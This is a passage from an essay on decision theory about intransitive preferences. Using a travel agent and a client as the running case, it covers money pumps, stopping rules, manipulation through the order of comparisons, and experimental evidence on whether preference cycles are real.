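Some decisions can't wait. If the last cheap fares expire tonight while the client is on a plane, the agent can't show her the conflict. Sen's point about decisional inescapability applies to the agent, since doing nothing may leave her at home. He can prepare by asking her beforehand which rule to use in an emergency. If he hasn't, the opportunity criterion still offers some help, because a booking she can exchange for either of the other two holidays gives her more opportunity than the same booking without that right. A doctor treating an unconscious patient can't keep the alternatives open in this way if the treatment is irreversible.

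Other people have time and still can't decide. When students in Benjamin and colleagues' study refused to rank the plans in a cycle, they said in 46% of cases that they didn't know what they preferred, and in 14% that ranking was too hard. They found the plans equally good in only 15% of cases. Showing the conflict to someone who doesn't know what she prefers, and leaving the choice to her, doesn't help her decide. Sophie, the student choosing between physics, philosophy and political science, already knows about her cycle, so pointing it out would tell her nothing new.

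The helper can stay involved while the person decides. Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that talking to an AI system can prompt a person to reflect on what she wants, as talking to a friend might, and can help her commit to an option when several are on a par. This is a philosophical argument about people who are already rational, so it isn't evidence of how well such conversations would work for someone with cyclic preferences. Other people may welcome a rule. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants found the choices that broke the rule the most troubling to make, and reported switching all of them to what the rule would pick.

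A longer menu can also be a burden. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who goes home without jam when she is offered thirty flavours. By Sugden's criterion, she still has more opportunity than if she were offered only strawberry and one other. A defender of the criterion can reply that she could have taken the strawberry and that nobody is entitled to remove the other flavours for her own good. This reply is persuasive if she enjoys looking, but less so if she wanted jam and gave up.

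A better reply is that the agent can show the client three holidays first and let her ask for the rest. She still has every option, with less to read. But people often take what they see first, and the agent could put the city at the top because it pays him the most. The opportunity criterion gives no reason to object to this, since she could still have chosen the Alps or the beach. An agent who leaves the choice to her therefore has to present the options as carefully as he presents the conflict.

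## What happens when the helper acts more than once

So far the agent has made a single booking. But people change their bookings, usually for a fee, and a rule that is harmless in one choice can do a lot of harm when the agent follows it repeatedly.

Suppose the client has booked the beach and each change costs $1, which matters less to her than getting the holiday she prefers. She prefers the Alps to the beach, so she pays $1 to move to the Alps. She prefers the city to the Alps, so she pays another $1 for the city. She prefers the beach to the city, so she pays a third dollar to go back to the beach. She now has the booking she started with and is $3 poorer. Her preferences haven't changed, so the agent could lead her through the same three changes again.

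### The money pump

A series of swaps like this is a *money pump*. The first example appeared in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which credits the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. In the example, Mr. S. can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. For him, one step up in rank outweighs $500 in salary, but $1,000 outweighs two steps. The head of department charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate professor, and another $25 to move to full professor. The head then offers to make him an assistant professor again, which he prefers to being a full professor.

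In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) doubts that the story was originally about paying for something one could have kept for free. Davidson and colleagues first argue that Mr. S. can't choose rationally because, whichever post he takes, he prefers another. The name "money pump" dates from 1965.

The head of department wants Mr. S.'s money, but a travel agent can cause the same loss without wanting anything for himself. Suppose the fees go to the airline, and the agent rebooks the client whenever she prefers another holiday to the one she has. She asks for each change, and each is worth a dollar to her, so he won't find a mistake if he reviews the changes one at a time.

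The money pump works only if the client will pay something to get what she prefers. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends this assumption by arguing that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin, however small. A client who never pays for a change can't lose money this way, but the agent may still rebook her endlessly if changes are free.

### Looking ahead

One might expect a client who knows about all three offers to refuse the first. In fact she should usually accept it and refuse the next, as Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, explains. Suppose the offers stop as soon as she refuses one. She can use *backward induction*, which means working out what she would do at the last offer and reasoning back from there:

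1. At the third offer, she would have the city and would have paid $2. She prefers the beach to the city even after paying $3, so she would accept.
2. At the second offer, she would have the Alps and would have paid $1. Accepting would eventually bring her back to the beach, $3 poorer. She prefers the Alps at $1, so she would refuse.
3. At the first offer, accepting therefore gets her the Alps for $1. She prefers that to the beach for nothing, so she accepts.

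She makes one change and ends up with a holiday she prefers to her original one. She would refuse the first offer only if she liked the beach at $3 better than the Alps at $1, which would be odd for someone who prefers the Alps to the beach.

This escape depends on the offers ending when she refuses. Rabinowicz describes a three-round pump with a persistent trader, who repeats any refused offer in the next round. Her final outcome then depends only on how many changes she accepts.

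| Changes she accepts | Holiday she ends up with | Total she pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beach | $0 |
| 1 | Alps | $1 |
| 2 | City | $2 |
| 3 | Beach | $3 |

She prefers each result to the one in the row above. In the last round she will accept whatever the trader offers, because she prefers it to what she has. She knows this in the second round, so refusing then would only mean one fewer change in total, which she likes less. The same is true in the first round. So she accepts all three offers and pays $3 for the beach, even though she foresaw everything. Rabinowicz proves that the result holds for any number of rounds, as long as the payments never reverse her preferences.

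Conscientious helpers can be as persistent as swindlers. An agent who reminds the client every week that she could have a holiday she prefers is repeating his offers, just as the trader does.

Critics of backward induction object that it requires a person to trust her own future choices even after she has chosen irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this objection with a different series of offers. In the case of the client with the beach booking, the trader first offers to let her keep the beach and to make no more offers if she pays him $1. If she refuses, he offers her the city in exchange for the beach, for free. If she refuses that too, he offers her the Alps on the same terms.

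At the third offer, she would take the Alps. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to the Alps, so she would accept it and take the city. Refusing the first offer would then lead to the city, so she accepts it and pays $1 for the beach. She could have kept the beach for nothing by refusing all three offers. By backward induction, she would accept any offer she reached, and accepting ends the series, so she never has to predict what she would do after an irrational choice. If she would always pay one cent more for the holiday she prefers, a longer series can lead her to pay over a million dollars at the first offer.

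She might try to protect herself by refusing any offer that could lead to a result she would never pick from the full list, such as paying for the beach when she could have it free. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that the reasoning still holds, because she can foresee that refusing will get her the city, and she prefers the beach at $1 to the city.

A cycle can also make someone miss a gain. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) gives an example that we can adapt to the holidays. The client has the beach. The trader will offer her the city, then the Alps, then the beach plus $1, and will stop if she refuses. She prefers the Alps to the last offer, so if she had the Alps, she would keep them. Accepting the Alps would therefore leave her with the Alps, and she prefers the city, so she would refuse the second offer too. Accepting the city would then leave her with the city,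 and she prefers the beach, so she refuses the first offer and misses a free dollar.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson doesn't treat missing a sure gain as a sign of irrationality, because it can happen to people with consistent preferences. Suppose a trader keeps offering someone more money, without end, but takes it all back and charges her extra if she never stops accepting. Wherever she stops, she could have had more. Gustafsson argues that foresight will at least keep her from accepting forever and ending up poorer than she began. So the endless series doesn't show that people with consistent preferences are as easy to exploit as people with cyclic preferences.

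### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different defence, *resolute choice*. A resolute person chooses a plan at the start and follows it even when she would otherwise prefer to depart from it. The client could plan to move to the Alps and then refuse every further offer. Rabinowicz points out that to do this she must be able to choose from the full list of results. If she thinks none of them is worth choosing, she has no plan to follow.

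*Money-Pump Arguments* rejects six versions of resolute choice. If the client follows her plan while preferring to depart from it, she acts against everything she cares about at that moment. If adopting the plan changes her preferences, she avoids the money pump by giving up her cyclic preferences, which supports the argument against having them. If the plan makes her unable to accept later offers, she could bind herself at the start, an option the original series of offers didn't include.

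She might also refuse the third change because she minds paying for something she could have kept. But by then she has the city, has paid $2, and can no longer have the beach for free. Gustafsson thinks she would be treating a sunk cost as a reason, like someone who finishes a bad meal because it was expensive.

Rabinowicz thinks resolute choice is a desirable form of self-control but not something rationality requires. He compares a person at different times to a married couple with shared money. Suppose the wife prefers the Alps to the beach and the beach to the city, while the husband prefers the city to the Alps. A trader can charge her to switch from the beach to the Alps, charge him to switch from the Alps to the city, and charge her to switch back to the beach. The couple loses money even though neither has cyclic preferences and each choice is rational. Rabinowicz concludes that being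 open to exploitation doesn't by itself make cyclic preferences irrational, since a person may have good grounds for them.

Gustafsson disagrees. He holds that if preferences would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, however unlikely she is to meet a trader. He says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences usually do harm. The agent doesn't have to settle this dispute, because he only has to keep the client from losing money.

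An agent can also stick to a plan more easily than the client can. The client has to resist her own preference for the city, but the agent only has to follow her instruction, such as "change my booking once and no more." Gustafsson could fairly reply that hiring an agent gives the client an option she didn't have in the original series. That seems a good reason to hire one. But the agent still has to decide what to do if she calls from the Alps and asks for the city.

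### Two rules for stopping

An online post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that these arguments are about people who ignore their own past choices. An agent who remembers the client's earlier bookings can certainly stop the pump, but how well she does depends on what he does with the information. We can compare two rules:

- The *no-return rule*: never return to an option the client has given up.
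- The *no-downgrade rule*: never move to an option she ranks below one she held earlier.

Suppose she starts with the beach. Under the no-return rule, the agent moves her to the Alps and then to the city, and refuses to take her back to the beach. The rule ends the loop, but she has paid $2 to swap the beach for the city, which she likes less. She would have done better if the agent had never changed her booking.

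Under the no-downgrade rule, he moves her to the Alps and stops there, because she ranks the city below the beach. She has paid $1 for a holiday she prefers to her original one. Her preference for the city over the Alps remains unsatisfied.

| First booking | Result under the no-return rule | Result under the no-downgrade rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alps | Beach, $2 paid | City, $1 paid |
| Beach | City, $2 paid | Alps, $1 paid |
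| City | Alps, $2 paid | Beach, $1 paid |

The no-downgrade rule is better wherever she starts. It also stops her from returning to an earlier booking, because she gave that booking up only for one she prefers, so going back would be a downgrade. If she has a strict preference about every pair, she will prefer her final booking to all her earlier ones. The same rule would stop the self-torturer before he reached a setting he ranks below 0. The agent should include the fees in these comparisons, since a client might gladly pay for each of ten small improvements but not for all ten together.

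Gustafsson's point about sunk costs creates a problem for the no-downgrade rule. Suppose the beach sells out after the client has moved to the Alps, leaving only the Alps and the city, and she prefers the city. The agent would book the city for a new client with the same preferences, but the rule keeps this client in the Alps because she once had the beach.

It seems better for the agent to ignore earlier bookings that she can no longer have. Otherwise he would override a preference he could satisfy for the sake of one that nobody can. Ignoring them can't restart the money pump, because she can return to the beach only if it becomes available again, and he would then take it into account. But she may still give up a free booking at the beach, pay $2, and end up with the city. If the agent expects the beach to sell out, he should warn her before she gives it up.

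Like simply keeping an existing booking, the no-downgrade rule gives power to whoever made that booking.

### The order of comparisons

The agent can have a similar power before he books anything. Many people choose from a list by comparing two options, keeping the one they prefer, and comparing it with the next. If their preferences form a cycle, the order of the comparisons determines which option they end up with.

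| First comparison | She keeps | Next comparison | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach and city | Beach | Beach and Alps | Alps |
| City and Alps | City | City and beach | Beach |
| Alps and beach | Alps | Alps and city | City |

The holiday that the agent leaves out of the first comparison always wins. Adding home to the list makes no difference, since home loses every comparison and the last holiday to enter still wins.

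On longer lists the agent can do more damage. If the client has a strict preference about every pair, he can make any member of the top cycle win, because the members can be arranged in a single loop in which she prefers each to the next. The client in the earlier example would rather stay at home than visit the city. The agent first asks her to choose between the Alps and the beach, and she chooses the Alps. He then offers the city, which she prefers to the Alps, and finally home, which she prefers to the city. She ends up staying at home, although she prefers both the Alps and the beach to that. In the same way, a helper could get the hotel client to choose the hotel that is worse than another on price, location and comfort.

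The client may never notice. If the agent asks the original client to compare the beach with the city, and then the beach with the Alps, her answers fit the ordinary ranking Alps, beach, city. He never asks her to compare the city with the Alps, so her answers don't reveal a cycle.

This matters most when the agent has interests of his own. If the city earns him the highest commission, he can steer her to it by first asking her to choose between the Alps and the beach. This works even if he tells no lies and she answers sincerely. He should ask about every pair before he eliminates anything, so that the order can't determine the result. With three holidays, this takes only one extra question.

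Asking about every pair of ten holidays takes 45 questions instead of nine, but the agent can use fewer. After the nine comparisons, it can ask her to compare the winner with each holiday not yet compared with it, which takes at most eight more questions. If she prefers the winner to all of them, it is her best option and would have won in any order. If she prefers another holiday to the winner, her preferences form a cycle, because the winner beat that holiday through a chain of earlier comparisons. The agent should then tell her so instead of presenting the winner as her choice.

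The agent could also choose the order at random, which gives each of the three holidays an equal chance. But this can still lead to a bad result. For the client who would rather stay at home than visit the city, a random order of all four options leaves her at home one time in twelve.

If the agent earns a fee for every change, he profits from her cycle even if he only does what she asks. A flat fee would remove this incentive. If he does charge per change, he should tell her the total cost before each one, and whether she has already had the holiday she is switching to.

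### How the five approaches hold up

An agent who acts only where the client's preferences agree can avoid the money pump by changing her booking only when the new one belongs to a higher group. He would move her from home to the beach, but not from the beach to the Alps. However, if he accepts any option in the top cycle, he could leave her paying $3 for a beach holiday she could have had for free. She prefers the beach at $3 to the city at $2, the city at $2 to the Alps at $1, and the Alps at $1 to the free beach, so the beach at $3 is in the top cycle too. The covering test rules it out, because the free beach covers it. But Gustafsson shows that someone who applies the test afresh at each swap can still go from the free beach through the whole cycle to the beach at $3, since nothing covers the expensive option once the free one is no longer available. If the agent asks about every pair,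 the order of his questions doesn't affect either test, but he still has to choose among the holidays that remain.

Repair prevents both problems if the agent asks about every pair and sticks to one repaired ranking. With the ranking Alps, beach, city, he changes a beach booking to the Alps once and then stops. But three rankings are equally close to her preferences. If he makes a new repair each time she complains, choosing the ranking that satisfies her latest complaint, he will take her around the cycle as before.

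As long as the strengths of her preferences don't change, choosing by the smallest worst defeat leads to the same booking each time, regardless of the order of the questions. A lottery also uses all the comparisons at once. But after the draw she would pay to exchange the result for a holiday she prefers, so the agent has to treat the draw as final.

If the client calls all three holidays excellent and the agent goes by these categories, he can leave her booked at the beach and save her the fees. Andreou's principle also rules out paying to return to the same option. Since the client judges each holiday by itself, the agent can't control the result by choosing the order in which he offers pairs, but the original booking may determine it.

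Leaving the choice to the client does least to prevent the pump. She can pay for all three changes herself, and Sugden's opportunity criterion gives the agent no reason to object to the offers, since she was free to keep the beach. He can show her all three comparisons at once so that their order doesn't decide the result. He can also tell her before the first change that three changes will cost $3 and bring her back to the beach. If she still wants to make them, this approach requires him to let her.

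## Whether preference cycles are real and whether they are mistakes

The agent has so far taken the client's preferences as she stated them. If she produced the cycle by answering a question carelessly, he should repair it. But if she would give the same answers every time and has a reason for each, repairing the cycle would replace her judgment with his. Psychologists and economists have tried since the 1950s to tell these cases apart, mostly by asking people to choose between small gambles.

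### Gambles designed to produce a cycle

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) built five gambles that he expected some people to rank in a circle.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

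Participants saw each prize as a number but each chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore a difference of one twenty-fourth in the chances and choose the larger prize, so they would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to e. He expected the same people to notice the larger difference in chances between a and e and choose e.

Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight whose first answers mostly fitted this pattern. Selecting people this way is reasonable for finding out whether anyone has a stable cycle, but it can't show how common cycles are. The eight then chose between every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of them had majority choices that broke transitivity, and his statistical test rejected transitivity for five. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, d over e 85%, and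 e over a 85%.

Cycles were less common when the chances differed more. Among 36 other students who took only a short test, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles, but six did when Tversky doubled the differences between the chances.

### Consistent rankings that change from day to day

A client whose tastes change can seem to have cyclic preferences that she never held at any one time, even if the agent asks about each pair many times. Suppose she ranks the holidays by scenery, swimming or evenings out depending on her mood, and she is in each mood a third of the time.

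| Her ranking that day | Alps or beach | Beach or city | City or Alps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alps, beach, city | Alps | Beach | Alps |
| Beach, city, Alps | Beach | Beach | City |
| City, Alps, beach | Alps | City | City |
| Her choice on two days in three | Alps | Beach | City |

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) give the example of an academic who teaches in three buildings and always meets her student at whichever place is closest to where she has just taught. She has an ordinary ranking of the places every day, but an agent who asked her about each pair on many days would find a cycle in her majority choices. Regenwetter and his colleagues argue that Tversky's participants may have been like this.

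There is a limit to what changing rankings can explain. Each ranking in the table agrees with two of the three preferences in the cycle, and no ranking can agree with all three. Whatever mixture of rankings she has, it follows that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2,

where P is the share of the time she makes each choice. This condition is known as the *triangle inequality*. The client in the table is exactly at the limit, with three shares of two thirds. If she made each choice 80% of the time, the shares would add up to 240%, and no mixture of rankings could produce them.

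For a cycle of five options, the limit is 400%. The five shares for Tversky's participant add up to 410%, but with only 20 choices per pair, luck could explain the excess. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the limits together and found that a mixture of rankings would produce results at least this far outside them about a third of the time. By their test, only one of Tversky's eight participants clearly exceeded the limits.

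They then ran the experiment again with 18 students they hadn't selected in any way. Each student made 818 choices, covering an updated version of Tversky's gambles, a set with equal average values, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and coffees. Of the 54 sets of results, two broke the limits significantly, both from the same student. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 sets of data from earlier experiments that had pooled many people's answers, and only four broke the limits significantly, about as many as chance would produce.

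These results are good evidence that stable cycles are uncommon, but weaker evidence that they don't exist. Suppose a client has the holiday cycle but gives her true preference only two thirds of the time. Her choices will look the same as those of the client with three moods, so this test can't detect her cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data. They prefer to explain the data with consistent rankings because these fit well while allowing fewer possible preferences.

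### Errors and response times

People also misread questions and press the wrong button. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) note that earlier researchers had struggled to tell true violations of transitivity from random errors. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum addresses this by asking each question more than once in the same session. If we assume that a person's real preferences stay the same during the session, then whenever she answers the same question differently, at least one of her answers must be an error. We can therefore estimate how often she makes errors from how often her answers change.

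Suppose the client has a consistent ranking and answers each question wrongly 10% of the time. She will change her answer to a repeated question 18% of the time. Her answers will form a cycle 9% of the time, but she will give the same cycle twice in a row only 0.7% of the time. An agent who sees the same cycle twice therefore has much better evidence that it is real than one who sees it once. Birnbaum's experiments with repeated questions have mostly found few people who repeat a cycle.

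Errors can also break the triangle inequality. Suppose the client always ranks the Alps first, the beach second and the city third, but errs 5% of the time on neighbouring pairs and 30% of the time on the Alps and the city. She then chooses the Alps over the beach 95% of the time, the beach over the city 95% of the time, and the city over the Alps 30% of the time, which adds up to 220%. Her majority choices don't form a cycle, though, because she still chooses the Alps over the city 70% of the time. In a majority cycle, all three shares are above 50%, and errors that are equally likely in both directions pull them towards 50%, which lowers the total. An agent who finds a majority cycle with shares that add up to well above 200% can therefore rule out changing rankings, errors of this kind, and any combination of the two as explanations.

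*Risky decision making* concludes that the earlier evidence for cycles wasn't decisive, because people might have had several true rankings and also made errors. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, try to solve this problem by measuring how long people take to choose. People usually choose faster and more consistently the more strongly they prefer one option to the other, so if cycles came from errors, most should include at least one slow choice.

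They applied this idea to two earlier experiments on choices between lotteries. They counted a choice as fast if the participant's average time for it was below that participant's median. In the first experiment, the average participant's majority choices formed 19.5 of 95 possible cycles, and 54% of the cycles formed contained only fast choices. In the second, they formed 47.2 of 306 possible cycles, and 90% of those formed contained only fast choices. If speed were unrelated to cycles, we would expect about one in eight three-option cycles to contain only fast choices.

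Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also developed a stricter test, which accepts a preference between two options only if choices and response times together reveal it, whatever pattern the errors follow. They report that a substantial number of cycles pass, and conclude that this settles the debate. This is the best evidence so far that some people really have cyclic preferences, at least over lotteries. But the conclusion depends on speed being a reliable sign of how strongly someone prefers an option. A client who misunderstands the brochure the same way every time could answer quickly and still be mistaken.

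### Regret

If some cycles are real, the agent has to ask whether the client could have good reasons for one. Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed in the 1980s, gives one possible reason. Suppose the client can have one of three travel vouchers, and the roll of a die determines what each is worth.

| Voucher | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
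|---|---|---|---|
| K | $14 | $2 | $2 |
| L | $9 | $9 | $0 |
| M | $6 | $6 | $6 |

Each voucher is worth $6 on average. The client compares what she would get with what the other voucher would have paid, and large differences affect her more than proportionately. For simplicity, suppose each difference counts as its square, added for a gain and subtracted for a loss. If she takes L instead of K, she loses $5 on a low roll, gains $7 on a middle roll and loses $2 on a high roll, which gives −25 + 49 − 4 = +20. Taking M instead of L gives −9 − 9 + 36 = +18, and taking K instead of M gives 64 − 16 − 16 = +32. All three totals are positive, so she prefers L to K, M to L, and K to M.

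The general theory assigns a number Ψ(x, y) to getting x when the alternative would have given y. A person chooses the option for which the probability-weighted average of these numbers is positive. The numbers resemble those in SSB utility, but here the person compares what two options yield in the same event. *Regret aversion* means that one large difference counts for more than two smaller ones that add up to it. That is, if x > y > z, then Ψ(x, z) > Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z).

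Regret aversion allows the client's cycle but never its reverse. On a low roll, her three comparisons give −25 − 9 + 64 = +30. The total is also positive on a middle roll (+24) and a high roll (+16), because one large difference outweighs the two smaller ones each time. The reverse cycle would require all three comparisons to come out at zero or below overall, which is impossible because their combined total is positive on every roll.

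Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) tested this prediction in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*. In earlier experiments, people often put a higher price on a bet with a large prize, but chose a bet with a better chance of winning when offered both. Some economists attributed this *preference reversal* to the way experimenters had asked for prices. Loomes and colleagues therefore asked participants only to choose between two options at a time, and still found systematic cycles in the direction regret theory predicts. *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* reports that cycles in later experiments also ran more often in this direction than in the opposite one. Cycles were more frequent, and more of them ran in the predicted direction, when participants saw the options in a table like the one above, which makes it easy to see what one might regret.

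Errors can still produce more cycles in one direction than the other. The client who errs 10% of the time produces one cycle 8.1% of the time and its reverse only 0.9% of the time, because the reverse requires two errors instead of one. If most participants share a ranking, most of the cycles their errors produce will run in the same direction. Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated the experiments and found that consistent preferences with errors could explain the results, though Regenwetter and colleagues point out that this required error rates above 25% in some cases. The imbalance can also be small. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* tabulates a case from Starmer and Sugden's 1998 experiments in which 10 of 90 sets of choices formed a cycle in one direction and three in the other. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 9% of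 the time.

Researchers can make cycles much more common by designing options to produce them. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used sets of lotteries in which each is more likely than not to beat the next, like the three lotteries over nine holidays described earlier. For some sets, a cycle was the most common pattern of preferences. Butler and Pogrebna thought that changing but consistent preferences could not explain all the cycles. However, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that Birnbaum later explained the choices by changing preferences combined with errors.

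Even if the client's regret is real, it may not matter for the booking, because she can regret taking L only if she learns what K would have paid. A traveller who books the Alps will find out whether it snowed there, but she may never know how much she would have enjoyed the city. The agent should ask whether she expects to feel the regret that her preferences are meant to prevent. If she does, she has a reason for her cycle. When Herweg and colleagues showed people their own cycles, many kept them.

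### Small differences that add up

Regret is one example of a more general way of comparing options. A person can look at each respect in which two options differ, decide how large an advantage each difference gives, and add up the advantages. Tversky proved that when options differ in three or more respects, this method guarantees transitive preferences only if each advantage is proportional to the difference, measured on some scale for that respect. If larger differences count for disproportionately more or less, some set of options will produce a cycle. So someone can have cyclic preferences even if she considers all the information every time.

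Tversky thought preference cycles also occur outside the laboratory. He describes a car buyer who starts with a basic model at $2,089 and agrees to power steering, a radio, power brakes and other accessories, because each costs little compared with the car. The car with every accessory costs $2,593, and the buyer would rather have the basic model and keep the $504 difference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that the most common cycles in their data also involved a series of small trade-offs. In their example, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up a much better chance for a much larger prize. This is the reverse of the pattern Tversky designed his gambles to produce, so ignoring small differences in probability can't explain both.

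Whether such a cycle is a mistake depends on why the person ignored the small differences. In a second experiment, Tversky asked students to choose between college applicants who differed in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. None of those he interviewed afterwards had realised that their choices formed cycles. One student thought he must have made a mistake, but called the rule that would produce such choices reasonable once Tversky explained it. Tversky doubted that using it was irrational. Ignoring small differences saves effort and usually leads to a choice close to the one a person would make with more thought. An agent with time to consider the small differences could reasonably do so, provided the client ignored them to save effort and not because they don't matter to her.

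The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have used longer chains, called *spectrum arguments*, to argue that even "better than" may form cycles. Suppose a person compares a year of agony with two years of pain that is 10% less intense. The two years seem worse. Four years of pain that is 10% milder again seem worse still. After 50 such steps, the pain is a faint ache with half a percent of the original intensity. If "worse than" is transitive, the ache must be worse than the year of agony, but many people think the ache is better. Unlike in the self-torturer case, a person could feel the difference at every step, so the argument doesn't depend on differences too small to notice.

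A defender of the cycle can say that different things matter in different comparisons. When two pains are almost equally intense, duration decides which is worse, but no duration makes a faint ache as bad as agony. The principle is attractive, but the example is a poor test of it. By the fiftieth step the ache lasts more than a quadrillion years, and nobody can imagine that well enough to trust their judgment about it. The car buyer's case is more persuasive because it involves a few accessories and ordinary sums of money. That also makes it easier to correct. If the salesman shows the buyer the total price before each purchase, the buyer may refuse one of the accessories.

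### Describing the options more finely

Many philosophers and economists reply that apparently reasonable cycles aren't really cycles, because the descriptions of the options leave something out. In Broome's best-known example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he would think himself a coward if he turned down the mountains. On Broome's view, "home after turning down Rome" and "home after turning down the mountains" are different options. Maurice can then have a consistent ranking, with home after turning down Rome first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and home after turning down the mountains.

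This reply is less useful than it seems, because it can remove any cycle. The agent could describe the holiday client's options as "the Alps instead of the beach", "the Alps instead of the city", and so on. She then has six options instead of three, and each appears in only one of her choices, so her preferences can't conflict, whatever she chose. If people may always describe options this finely, transitivity rules out almost no pattern of choices and can't be used to show that anyone has made a mistake.

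Broome therefore counts two descriptions as different options only if the difference gives a person a good reason to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a reason, but the order of pages in a brochure isn't. Under this rule some preferences can violate transitivity, but someone must first judge which reasons are good. An agent who repairs a cycle by reversing as few preferences as possible has already made such a judgment, even if he thinks he hasn't, because he treats the Alps as the same option whether she could have had the beach or the city.

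*What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) discusses the arguments of Paul Anand, a critic of transitivity. Anand replies to Broome that preferences can reasonably change when someone adds or removes an option. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared preference with length, which we couldn't measure if "longer than" weren't transitive. Anand suggests a comparison with sport instead. The top team in a league may regularly lose to a weaker team whose style works well against it, and nobody considers that a contradiction.

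Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, also argues that we can't infer what someone would choose from all three options from her preferences between pairs, so a cycle need not make her choice impossible. Klimenko suggests scoring each option by how strongly she prefers it, on average, to everything on the menu. With the strengths of 3, 2 and 1 used earlier, the Alps score (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3, while the beach and the city each score −1/3. She would choose the Alps, though she would still rather have the city than the Alps. The beach and the city tie on this menu, although she prefers the beach when only those two are available.

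Veit argues that no single theory of rationality determines whether transitivity is correct. Biologists, economists and psychologists use models for different purposes, and transitivity may be a helpful simplification for some and misleading for others. An economist who wants to assign a number to every option has to assume transitivity, even if real people sometimes violate it, but a researcher studying how people compare gambles would miss what they actually do by assuming it.

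Veit's view is useful for the agent too. To predict which holiday the client will choose from the next pair she sees, he should keep the cycle, because it gives the right prediction. A consistent ranking may be worth some loss of accuracy if he is planning ten years of her holidays. But neither use shows what would be best for her, so if he makes her preferences consistent because a ranking is convenient, he should not claim to have discovered what she really wants.

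### Answers the client had to give

Some cycles may appear only because the person couldn't say that she had no preference. In most experiments on transitivity, participants had to choose one option from every pair. Regenwetter and colleagues object that this makes people seem to have complete preferences whether they do or not. It also makes false cycles more likely, because people with no preference between two options choose each about half the time.

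Asking more often doesn't solve this problem. A client who can't compare the three holidays and picks at random will produce a cycle about one time in four. If the agent asks about each pair 21 times, her majority choices will form a cycle just as often. More questions do help the agent see how small the majorities are. A client who chooses the Alps 11 times and the beach 10 times hasn't shown a preference for the Alps.

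The same problem affects AI systems that learn from people's comparisons, because developers usually don't let people say that they can't compare two responses. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that someone forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the system, because she may choose at random and reverse her choice the next time. A system designed on the assumption that people can compare any two options would treat the reversal as a fault in her reasoning, even though the forced choice caused it.

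The remedy is to let people answer "neither" or "I can't say". Regenwetter and colleagues report that when another study allowed people to express indifference, consistent rankings with ties also fitted their choices. A travel agent can easily offer the same answers, and a client who gives them for all three pairs has no cycle.

### Telling noise from a real cycle in one client

The experiments suggest that an agent who sees a single cycle should first suspect that the way he asked caused it. Suppose 5% of clients really have the holiday cycle, the rest have consistent rankings, and everyone answers each question wrongly 10% of the time. A client whose answers form a cycle once has about a 30% chance of being one of the 5%. If she gives the same cycle again, the chance rises to about 81%. The 5% is an assumption, and the calculation treats her errors as independent. If she remembers and repeats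 her first answers, the second round adds little evidence. Both Tversky and Regenwetter's group mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember, and the agent could do the same with questions about hotels or flights.

Before deciding how to help, the helper should also ask again on another day, because tastes can stay the same for an hour and change by the following week.

| Source of the cycle | What the agent is likely to find | What he should do |
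|---|---|---|
| Errors | The cycle rarely returns, even in the same session | Repair it, using all the repeated answers |
| Changing tastes | A consistent ranking each day, but not always the same one | Find out which ranking she is likely to have when she travels |
| Forced answers | Small majorities, and "I can't say" when he allows it | Book any of the holidays she can't compare |
| Cyclic preferences | The same cycle on different days, with large majorities and quick answers | Leave her preferences as they are and choose by a further rule |

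Few clients would sit through 20 rounds of questions about a holiday. Two rounds on each of two days take only 12 questions, which is enough to notice most careless answers but not to measure how often a client would choose each holiday. Response times are even less informative for one person, who may have paused to answer the phone. The extra questions would be worthwhile for a choice between medical treatments, but for a booking worth a few hundred dollars, the travel agent would do better to spend the time asking about the client's reasons.

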